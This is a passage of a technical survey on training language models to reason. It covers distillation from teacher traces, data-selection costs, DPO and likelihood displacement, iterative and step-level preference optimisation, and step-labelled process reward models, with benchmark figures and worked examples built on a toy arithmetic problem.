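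These words reflect different habits. Gpt-oss mostly follows one line of deduction to its end, while R1 often starts a new idea before it has worked out the last one. On Roger's problem, gpt-oss would write "2 cans of 3 make 6, thus 11", while R1 might consider whether Roger had lost a ball, try counting cans, and return to the sum later. A strong model can probably recover from such detours because it recognises the right approach when it returns to it, but the student models copied the detours and often got stuck in them.

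Two interventions support this explanation. When Li, Xi and colleagues deleted steps at random, models trained on gpt-oss traces became much worse, while those trained on R1 traces lost little and sometimes improved. Many of R1's steps were therefore dispensable. Dropping the R1 traces that branched most often raised average accuracy by up to 3.6 points. Training the models for longer and allowing them longer answers did not close the gap between the two groups.

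The difference between routine and decisive tokens may also explain a result about the loss function. Yu, Liang and colleagues compared the usual penalty, −log p, with a newer one, −p, where p is the probability the student gives to the next token. Under −p, tokens to which the student gives a very low probability hardly affect training. The −p penalty worked better on simple chains but much worse on long, complex ones, perhaps because a student has to learn some unlikely turns in the reasoning to write such a trace.

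Testing every candidate teacher by training a student would be expensive. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose a cheaper test. Each teacher i rephrases the same sample of problems in at most 100 tokens, and the untrained student, with parameters θ₀, reads the results. The teacher's score is the student's average loss:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\mathcal{L}^{100}(x_j, y_{ij}, \theta_0)\right]$$

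Here x_j is problem j and y_ij is teacher i's rephrasing of it. The test selects the teacher with the lowest score, meaning the one whose wording is most probable under the student model. In a trial with 1,000 maths problems, teachers with higher scores produced worse students. The test selected QwQ-32B as the teacher for the main maths experiments.

This is compatible with the finding by Li, Xi and colleagues that the better teacher had the higher loss. They measured the loss of trained students over whole traces, where R1's many predictable tokens lower the average. The rephrasing test covers only the wording of the problem, so it can detect an unfamiliar style but not reasoning that wanders later in the trace. A careful developer would need to check for both.

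### The computing cost of selecting and writing traces

The seven GPU-hours for s1 cover only training. Muennighoff and colleagues selected the 1,000 training traces from 59,029 that they had a model write. At the 1.2 cents per example that DeepSeek reported, generating all 59,029 would cost about $700, many times the price of the training run. At the same rate, OpenThoughts' 1.2 million traces would cost about $14,000.

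Training on large sets of traces costs more than writing them. Both of s1's training runs took about 25 GPU-seconds per trace. At that rate, training a 32-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million traces would take roughly 8,000 GPU-hours and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Finding the recipe took even more training, since a thousand experiments with 31,600 traces each add up to about 30 million training examples, counting repeats, or about 26 times the size of the final dataset.

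Discarding problems before the teacher has written whole traces for them can save money. In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same group judged difficulty from the first 100 tokens of traces that ran to as many as 91,000. These first tokens usually restate the problem. The researchers added random noise to the student's parameters until its loss on these tokens had doubled or tripled, and found that the loss was then higher on hard problems. They used the next several hundred tokens to identify examples that would change the student in similar ways, so that a few could replace many.

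*From Weeks to Hours* turns this into a procedure for writing new data. The teacher writes 100 tokens for every problem, continues to 1,000 tokens for the harder ones, and finishes only a varied selection. A student trained on 5,000 finished traces matched one trained on the 89,000 maths traces in the first version of OpenThoughts, using a fifty-third of the computation, and with 7,500 traces it did 2.5 points better. Better selection may not explain all of the gain, because the 89,000 traces came from R1 and the new ones from QwQ-32B, which Guha and colleagues had already found to be the better teacher.

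The opposite approach is to put more work into each example. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Contrasts*, had a small maths model explore many solutions to about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, then compared successful attempts with failed or long-winded ones, noted where they diverged, and used these notes to write a new solution. The researchers kept the new solution only if its answer was right.

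A student trained on 30,000 of these solutions averaged 50.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 48.3% and 49.4% for training on two sets of about 590,000 filtered solutions each. The gain seems to come from the comparison with failures. When gpt-5-mini rewrote good solutions without seeing a bad one, the student reached only 47.5%, slightly less than with the same number of unedited solutions from the search. These problems are much easier than s1's, so the result may not hold for long traces.

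Fine-tuning took 10 GPU-hours on the small set and 192 on the large one. Writing the small set takes more computation, but Liu and colleagues estimate that the savings in fine-tuning make up for this after two models. Each model saves 182 GPU-hours, so their estimate implies that writing the small set takes at most about 364 GPU-hours more than writing the large one. The small set is therefore a good choice for a laboratory that trains many versions of a model. A group that trains only one would use less computation with the 590,000 ordinary solutions, but would lose a point or two of accuracy.

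## Preferring one whole chain over another

Liu and colleagues used failed attempts to improve their training solutions, but trained their student only on the finished text. Preference optimisation also trains the student on the failures. For a question x, each preference pair has a chosen chain y_w and a rejected chain y_l (for "win" and "lose"). In Roger's problem, the chosen chain might be the earlier chain A, which ends in 11, and the rejected one chain B, which adds 5 + 2 + 3. A person, another model or a program can decide which is better. With SFT, chain B can only be used as an example to copy or left out, while preference optimisation makes it less likely relative to chain A.

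### How DPO turns a pair into a loss

The older way to learn from pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on the pairs with a single loss can replace both steps.

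They start from a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives over 99%.

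RLHF looks for the model π with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty. The penalty is β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses, where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from the end of SFT. It keeps the new model from drifting too far from the old one. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

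The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both chains in a pair answer the same question, so the Z(x) terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. The rest depends only on probabilities that a computer can calculate. Putting this difference into the first formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

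$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big), \qquad \rho_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here ρ_w is the log-ratio of the chosen chain and ρ_l is that of the rejected one. A chain's log-ratio is zero when training starts, positive if the chain becomes more likely than under the reference model, and negative if it becomes less likely. The formula is the usual loss for a classifier that picks the better of two options, with β times the log-ratio as each option's score.

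β sets how far the model has to move before the loss is satisfied. With β = 0.1, a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios counts as a reward difference of 1, and the loss is still 0.313. With β = 0.5, the same gap counts as 5 and the loss is below 0.01, so training has little reason to continue. A large β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

The gradient raises the probability of the chosen chain and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the current scores rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation, none of which is a reasoning task.

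### When the chosen chain becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so very different changes in the model can produce the same loss. Suppose again that a model can write only four chains for Roger's problem, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. A and C end in the answer 11. DPO with β = 0.1 trains the model to prefer A to B. In the table, C and D are assumed to keep their ratio of one to two.

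| | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | Loss | Probability of A | Probability of answering 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A becomes more likely | +1 | −9 | 0.313 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| A becomes less likely | −2 | −12 | 0.313 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

In the last row, the loss has fallen by more than half, although the chosen chain is only about a seventh as likely as before. The model has almost stopped writing B, but most of the probability has gone to D, which ends in 12. The model is slightly worse at the problem than before training.

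Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for this fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

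The same thing happened with full responses when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The pairs were chosen to increase the refusal rate, but on the training prompts it fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses look too similar inside the model. A language model computes a list of numbers, its hidden embedding, at each point in a text. If S⁺ is the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and S⁻ the sum over the rejected one, their similarity score is

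$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. The score is zero for identical responses and usually negative for different responses of similar length. When Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from chat data, those with higher scores produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses. In the sets with the lowest scores, that probability rose.

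Pairs of reasoning chains are often very similar. Chains A and D share everything up to "5 + 6 =", so the probabilities of the shared steps cancel out of the loss. The loss then depends only on how probable "11" is relative to "12" at the end, and nothing in it keeps "2 cans of 3 make 6" likely. Where two chains diverge early but continue in similar words, making the rejected words less likely can also make similar words in the chosen chain less likely.

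However, overlapping text is only a rough warning sign of displacement. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, but their own score did. They did not test reasoning data.

### Right chains against wrong ones

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had seen the same problem on mathematics a few months earlier. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, they combined DPO with a loop like STaR's. In each round on GSM8K, the model wrote 30 chains per problem. A program marked them by their final answers and formed ten pairs per problem, each with a right chain as chosen and a wrong chain as rejected. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The trained model then wrote the next round's chains and served as that round's reference model.

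To keep the chosen chain likely, they added the SFT loss on that chain, divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

They used α = 1. In the table for Roger's problem, the two trained models have the same DPO loss, but chain A is about 20 times as likely in one as in the other. If A has 20 tokens, the extra term is 0.15 lower for the model that makes A more likely, so that model has the lower total loss.

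The starting model was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The figures are in per cent correct on GSM8K:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, prompted for a chain | 55.6 |
| DPO alone, one round | 61.8 |
| SFT on human-written chains | 63.5 |
| SFT on the model's own right chains, one round | 65.2 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 |
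| Round 4 | 81.6 |

With the same training pairs, adding the likelihood term to the first round of DPO raised the score by 11 points. The log-probability of the chosen chains rose during training with the term and fell without it. Starting plain DPO from a model already trained with SFT on the chosen chains did not help, and gave 60.3%.

The rejected chains also mattered. SFT on the right chains alone raised the probability of the wrong ones almost as much, presumably because the two share so much wording. That may be why SFT gained less than ten points, while the full method gained over 17.

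Repeating the procedure helped more than making more pairs at once. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while a second round with fresh chains gave 78.0%. Fresh pairs reflect the mistakes the model still makes, but they can become scarcer with each round. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer wrote wrong chains for many questions.

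The likelihood term made less difference outside GSM8K. After one round on ARC, the model scored 84.8% with the term and 82.8% without it. On the competition problems in MATH, it started at 12.5% and scored 17.7% with the term and 12.4% without it. Open models a fraction of the size now do much better, but the loop is still in use. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on training small models for legal reasoning, describes a general version in which the current model or a stronger teacher supplies new pairs in every round.

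Marking whole chains by their answers has the same weakness as answer filtering. The program could pair C with D from the four chains for Roger's problem. It would then train the model to prefer "2 cans of 3 make 5" to "2 cans of 3 make 6", because only C ends in 11. Pairing single steps instead of whole chains is one way to avoid this.

### Demonstrations and comparisons on one budget

A developer with a limited budget can spend it on chains for the model to copy or on pairs of chains with one marked as better. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested this choice in over 1,000 training runs, using models of up to 8 billion parameters and up to 20,000 examples per task. The tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and school mathematics. They call an SFT example a demonstration.

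For the mathematics data, GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations at $0.0023 each and judged the pairs at $0.0011 each. The cited estimates for human work are $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference. Judging costs about half as much as writing when a model does both, but it may cost more than writing when people do both. The human estimates do not come from mathematics, and they are well below the $2.89 per checked solution in the earlier budget for GSM8K.

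With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, it was usually better for most of the examples to be preferences. On summarising, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. For mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

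When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to a pretrained model, without any demonstrations, it improved little at mathematics, even with 10,000 preference pairs. Spending under 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised performance on benchmarks like GSM8K by 15 to 20%. At the GPT-4o prices, 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preferences would cost about $12, compared with $6,500 to $7,000 for human labour.

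To find out why such a small number of demonstrations helped, they read 50 of the model's answers to GSM8K problems. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt asked for steps in a set format. DPO alone produced some multi-step answers but did not teach the model the format. A little SFT taught the model to write chains, so DPO started with a reference model that could already write them.

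This fits with how the loss works. A pretrained model that rarely writes a chain gives both chains in a pair a very low probability. DPO can then widen the gap by making the rejected chain even less likely, without making the chosen one likely enough for the model to write it. Lowering β, which allows the model to move further from the reference model, helped slightly with mathematics.

The experiment used ready-made pairs, whereas in Pang and colleagues' loop the model generates its own and a program checks the answers at almost no cost. When answers are that easy to check, the price of a human or model judgement matters much less to the choice of method.

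### Preference optimisation in current reasoning models

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Olmo 3* that most developers of open reasoning models skip preference optimisation. They name SmolLM3 as an exception and use DPO themselves. Of the smaller 2026 models, Limite 1B used DPO and Mellum2 did not.

Olmo 3 Think comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. For each of the 200,000 prompts in the DPO data, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen trace and Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected one, so the data does not depend on checking answers. Ettinger and colleagues call this delta learning, because it relies on the difference in quality between the traces rather than on the quality of either.

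They compared DPO on the pairs with SFT on the chosen traces alone. An early 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.3% on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the chosen traces, which came from Qwen3 32B, lowered this to 64.5%, while DPO raised it to 72.9%. They suggest that the model had nothing to gain from copying these traces because it had already trained on better ones, but that it could still learn from the contrast with worse traces. The effect was large on AIME 2025, where SFT lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 52.8% and DPO raised it to 66.3%.

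Traces from two models of such different ability are also less alike than two traces from one model. By Razin and colleagues' account, this difference should reduce likelihood displacement, but Ettinger and colleagues do not report the probabilities of the chosen traces.

A second experiment compared results with and without each stage after SFT. The figures are percentages. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests instruction following.

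| Training of the 7B model | Average of ten | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO helped both on its own and as a step before reinforcement learning. It improved programming more than reinforcement learning did, but improved instruction following less. The scores come from a single evaluation run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

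The table cannot show whether DPO or reinforcement learning is the better method, because the two stages used different data. DPO used traces from Qwen3 32B, a stronger outside model, while reinforcement learning used other prompts and the model learned from rewards for its own attempts. A fair test would give both methods the same problems, starting model and number of chains. Timbers suspected that nobody had fully run this kind of comparison.

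Reinforcement learning takes clearly more computing power than DPO because it needs new traces throughout training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues used about 14 times as much computing power to write traces as to train on them. The run took 15 days at first and 6 days after they improved the software. With DPO, a laboratory needs to generate each trace only once and can reuse the pairs for several models.

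Olmo 3 fits Lambert's guess about when DPO helps most, since it had been trained on other models' outputs and still had flaws to fix. Its results are good evidence that DPO is worth trying on such a model, but weaker evidence that it is worth trying on a model that a leading laboratory has already refined through extensive reinforcement learning.

### Training a model to prefer shorter traces

Preference pairs can also make traces shorter. The chosen trace is short and reaches the right answer, while the rejected trace is longer and may also be right. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 16 traces for each of about 10,000 MATH problems and first built pairs with a recipe from the Kimi 1.5 model. The lengths below count only traces that reached the right answer.

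| Training | AIME 2024, % | Tokens | MATH-500, % | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 7,346 | 92.4 | 3,709 |
| DPO on the Kimi pairs | 51.3 | 6,144 | 90.4 | 2,777 |
| The same with a likelihood term | 55.8 | 6,077 | 92.8 | 2,373 |
| ChainPrune | 58.3 | 5,688 | 93.0 | 2,170 |

Plain DPO shortened the traces but made the model less accurate. Pan and colleagues found that training had lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected traces. Adding the same kind of likelihood term that Pang and colleagues had used shortened the traces further and restored accuracy on both AIME and MATH-500, though the loss had been small, at about one AIME problem and ten MATH-500 problems.

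Pan and colleagues partly blame the small edit distance between the traces in each pair. Razin and colleagues' results suggest length is the cause instead. In their chat data, the pairs most prone to displacement often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, because each extra token tends to add to the similarity score. Pairs used to train a model to write shorter traces always have a longer rejected trace, so they may be especially risky for plain DPO.

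ChainPrune's preference pairs did better than Kimi's. ChainPrune merges steps with the same meaning from different traces into a tree, then searches for a path to the correct answer that is short in both steps and tokens. Counting only tokens can favour a trace that splits the reasoning into many tiny steps. In Pan and colleagues' sample, only about a third of the correct traces with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps.

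### Preferences finer than right and wrong

A pair records which chain is better but not by how much or where. If a program checks only the answer, chains B and D for Roger's problem count as equally wrong, although D needs just one correction. Two papers from 2026 try to give DPO more information.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) uses a language model to score each chain from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. In its examples, a chain with good reasoning and a small arithmetic error gets about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2. If chain A scored 1, D 0.5 and B 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model would give a 62% probability that A is preferred to D and a 69% probability that A is preferred to B. The scores would also rank D above B, which marking the answers cannot do.

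A model attempted each of 450 problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step. The first round of DPO compared the best strategy for each problem with the other seven. The second compared original chains with corrected versions that used the same strategy. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 64.2% to 69.8% on DeepMath, one of the three sources of the training problems, and from 69.8% to 72.3% on GSM8K, which was not a source.

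It is less certain how much of this comes from the finer scores. The stated loss for each pair is the ordinary DPO loss, so the scores seem to affect training mostly through which chains are paired. The method also adds strategies and corrections that plain DPO lacks. In a closer comparison, Mohsin and colleagues trained the same model with binary and graded preferences and measured how often it won held-out comparisons. With all the data, the model won 58.9% using graded preferences and 56.4% using binary ones. With a quarter of the data, binary preferences were slightly ahead, at 46.8% against 45.6%.

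They also prove that knowing each chain's quality directly requires fewer samples than binary comparisons do, by a factor of about 24 for eight strategies. But the proof assumes that the scores are accurate. Their judge was a 7-billion-parameter model whose scores had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, which is good but leaves room for error. Scoring a chain well is also harder than checking its answer, because a judge would have to detect that the mistakes in chain C cancel out.

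Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HiPO*, divide each response into a restatement of the question, the reasoning and the answer. They compute a DPO loss for each segment and for the whole response, then add them with adjustable weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{L}_k$$

A developer could give more weight to the restatement if a model often misread questions like Roger's, or to the reasoning if the model often multiplied when it should have added.

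The results are mixed. With weight on both the restatement and the reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 76.2% to 90.1% on GSM8K and from 60.1% to 66.5% on MATH-500, while plain DPO gave 77.8% and 60.9%. The same settings lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 4.3% to 3.3%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less on GSM8K, rising from 81.8% to 85.5%, and lost four points on Minerva, another set of mathematics problems. With half of the weight on the reasoning, its AIME score fell from 7.3% to zero, a difference of only about two problems.

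The comparison also gives HiPO an advantage, because it trained on responses from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that GPT-4.1 had rewritten into the three segments. Plain DPO trained on the original responses, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4.1's clearer text rather than from the separate losses. A comparison between versions of HiPO avoids this problem, because they all used the rewritten responses. Training on the answer segment alone lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama. Training on the restatement alone raised Qwen's average by 4.5 points, and training on the reasoning alone raised Llama's by 1.6.

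## Preferring one step over another

HiPO puts all the reasoning in a response into one segment, so it cannot separate a good step from a bad one. A label on a whole chain has the same limit. It marks chain D for Roger's problem as wrong but doesn't show that only the last step, "5 + 6 = 12", is wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Wrong chains often contain many good steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps in model-written solutions to competition problems. About 86% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, but the labellers marked 73% of the steps as correct. They usually stopped at the first mistake, so most of the correct steps came before it. On hard problems, most chains contain an error, so labelling another chain as wrong gives a model little information.

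Whole-chain DPO does not train the steps that both chains share, and it can make good steps that appear only in the rejected chain less likely, along with the mistake. Comparing single steps that follow the same correct beginning avoids both problems.

### Pairs from a search tree

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization* (CPO), get such pairs from tree of thoughts, an earlier prompting method in which a model explores several candidates for each step. Their procedure has four parts:

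1. The model reads the question and the steps so far, then writes 10 candidates for the next step.
2. The same model judges whether each candidate helps to answer the question. It writes a short justification and then "likely", worth 10 points, or "impossible", worth 1. It does this several times, and the candidate's score is the average.
3. A program keeps the five best candidates, and the search continues from them until a step gives a final answer.
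4. Each step on the selected path becomes a chosen step. The other candidates that the model wrote at the same point, its siblings, become the rejected steps.

The training loss is the DPO loss with a longer prompt. If s is the question together with the selected steps so far, z_w the chosen next step and z_l a rejected sibling, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_l \mid s)}\right)$$

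A small tree for Roger's problem might have three candidates at each point, with two kept. The model first writes "2 cans of 3 make 6", "5 + 2 = 7" and "2 cans of 3 make 5", and the program drops the last. From "2 cans of 3 make 6", the model writes "5 + 6 = 11", "5 + 6 = 12" and "6 − 5 = 1". From "5 + 2 = 7", it writes "7 + 3 = 10" and two others. If the search selects the path that ends in 11, it produces four pairs:

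| Steps so far | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 cans of 3 make 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| None | 2 cans of 3 make 6 | 2 cans of 3 make 5 |
| 2 cans of 3 make 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 5 + 6 = 12 |
| 2 cans of 3 make 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The step "5 + 2 = 7" is rejected even though the program kept it during the search. "7 + 3 = 10" appears in no pair because the step before it is not on the selected path. Pairing the whole chains A and D would train only the final number, but pairing individual steps gives "2 cans of 3 make 6" two pairs of its own.

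Zhang, Du and colleagues tested CPO on seven datasets: three of questions that require combining facts, three of claims to check against evidence, and one of arithmetic problems. They used at most 300 test questions from each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and time per question on one A100 GPU.

| Model | Tree search | Seconds | SFT on selected paths | CPO | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
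| LLaMA2 7B | 39.1 | 1,749 | 38.3 | 40.9 | 38 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 45.8 | 2,187 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8 | 4,229 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 48 |

CPO raised the accuracy of three models by an average of 4.3 points over their ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. LLaMA2 7B gained 4.9 points, so the paper's introduction is wrong to describe the gain as "up to" 4.3. CPO also beat SFT on the selected paths by an average of 2.7 points, so using the rejected steps helped more than imitating the selected paths alone.

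After CPO training, the model writes a single chain, so it answers about as fast as it did before. Tree search took over 50 times as long on average, with a mean of 70 minutes per question for Mistral. CPO still needs the search to create its training data. About 200 questions yield 6,500 pairs. At the time per question in the table, running the search on those questions with LLaMA2 7B would take about 97 GPU-hours.

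There is less direct evidence that step pairs work better than whole-chain pairs. When Zhang, Du and colleagues paired whole paths from the same trees instead of individual steps, LLaMA2 7B's accuracy on one dataset fell by 4.6% in relative terms, or about 1.5 points, which put it below SFT. The dataset had a few hundred questions or fewer, so a gap this small could be chance.

### When the model misjudges its own steps

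CPO never uses the known answers, so nothing outside the model corrects its judgements. Tree search with LLaMA2 7B got 39.1% of the test questions right. If the training questions were about as hard, about 60% of the selected paths ended in a wrong answer, and CPO still treated their steps as the preferred ones.

Training on such flawed pairs can help because the search only has to find better steps than the model would usually write. LLaMA2 7B's tree search was three points more accurate than its ordinary chains. The gain seems to stop once the ordinary chains are as accurate as the tree search was before training. On the Bamboogle dataset, two rounds of CPO raised the accuracy of ordinary chains from 29.6% to 33.6%, which matched tree search before training, and a third round lowered it.

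Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. If the model regularly rates "2 cans of 3 make 5" above the correct step, CPO makes the mistake more likely. A path can also contain a false step and still reach the right answer. One of the paper's examples is a question about when the author of "Annabel Lee" joined the army. The path from tree search dates Edgar Allan Poe's enlistment to 16 August 1827, although it was in May, and then gives the correct year. In training, the false date would have been a chosen step.

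CPO also rejects some good steps, because it treats every sibling of the chosen step as worse. If one sibling were "3 and 3 is 6", training would make the model less likely to produce it. Zhang, Du and colleagues tried rejecting only siblings that scored lower than the chosen step, or only the lowest-scoring one, but accuracy hardly changed. The scores of single steps therefore seem to matter less than which path the search selects.

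Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, argue that accepting a wrong step often does more harm than rejecting a right one. A system builds on the mistakes it accepts, but it can ask for another step after rejecting a good one. This applies when a judge checks steps as a model writes them. In preference training, wrongly rejecting a step does more harm, because the model becomes less likely to write that step.

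### Step labels from people

Human judgements can replace the model's own. Lightman and colleagues' dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They also used "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones.

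Before joining the main project, labellers had to judge 30 test solutions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept testing them with hidden questions throughout the project. Labellers knew the final answer to each problem but did not see a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

To get more from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that their current scoring model rated highly even though the answer was wrong. In a smaller simulation, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. They collected almost 1.1 million labels, including quality checks and unfinished tasks. If each label took 30 seconds, which is a guess, the work took about 9,000 hours and would cost about $400,000 at the earlier budget's rate of $45 an hour.

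"Let's Verify Step by Step" used human labels of individual reasoning steps to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The product of these probabilities is the score of the whole solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem gave the correct answer to 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions in the same way gave 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final-answer labels and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

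These results concern choosing between finished solutions, because Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions. They cite an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, in which step labels and answer labels led to similar accuracy on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think step labels have an advantage only when there are more of them than in that study.

### Step labels from repeated completion

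In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) label steps automatically instead of using human labellers. They define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A second model, the completer, continues the solution N times from a given step, and a program checks each final answer. The step's soft estimate is the share of continuations that end correctly, and its hard estimate is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

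With eight continuations, made-up results for three possible first steps in Roger's problem might be:

| First step | Continuations ending in 11 | Soft estimate | Hard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cans of 3 make 6 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 2 cans of 3 make 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one continuation from "5 + 2 = 7", the completer corrects the mistake of adding cans to balls and starts again. This one recovery is enough for a hard estimate of 1. A recovery is more likely with more continuations, which is why hard estimates became less accurate when Wang, Li and colleagues used more than four continuations. Soft estimates kept improving, but scorers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

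Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, and the hard estimates matched 86% of their labels. That check used a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations. For the full dataset, they used a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight continuations, so its labels are probably less accurate.

The dataset covers about 440,000 solutions. If we guess that each has five steps, labelling the dataset takes nearly 18 million continuations. That is more than three times the number of chains that R1-Zero generated in training, although the continuations are much shorter. Wang, Li and colleagues say that this still costs far less than human labelling.

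They then used the scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a reward after every step. The figures are in per cent correct:

| Training of Mistral 7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| Reward from an answer-trained scorer | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Reward from the step scorer | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards did about two points better than answer rewards on both benchmarks, and the results for LLaMA2 7B were similar. However, the answer reward also came from a learned scorer. The experiment did not include rewards from a program that checks the answer, which are more reliable and are what current reasoning models usually train on.

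### Locating the first wrong step

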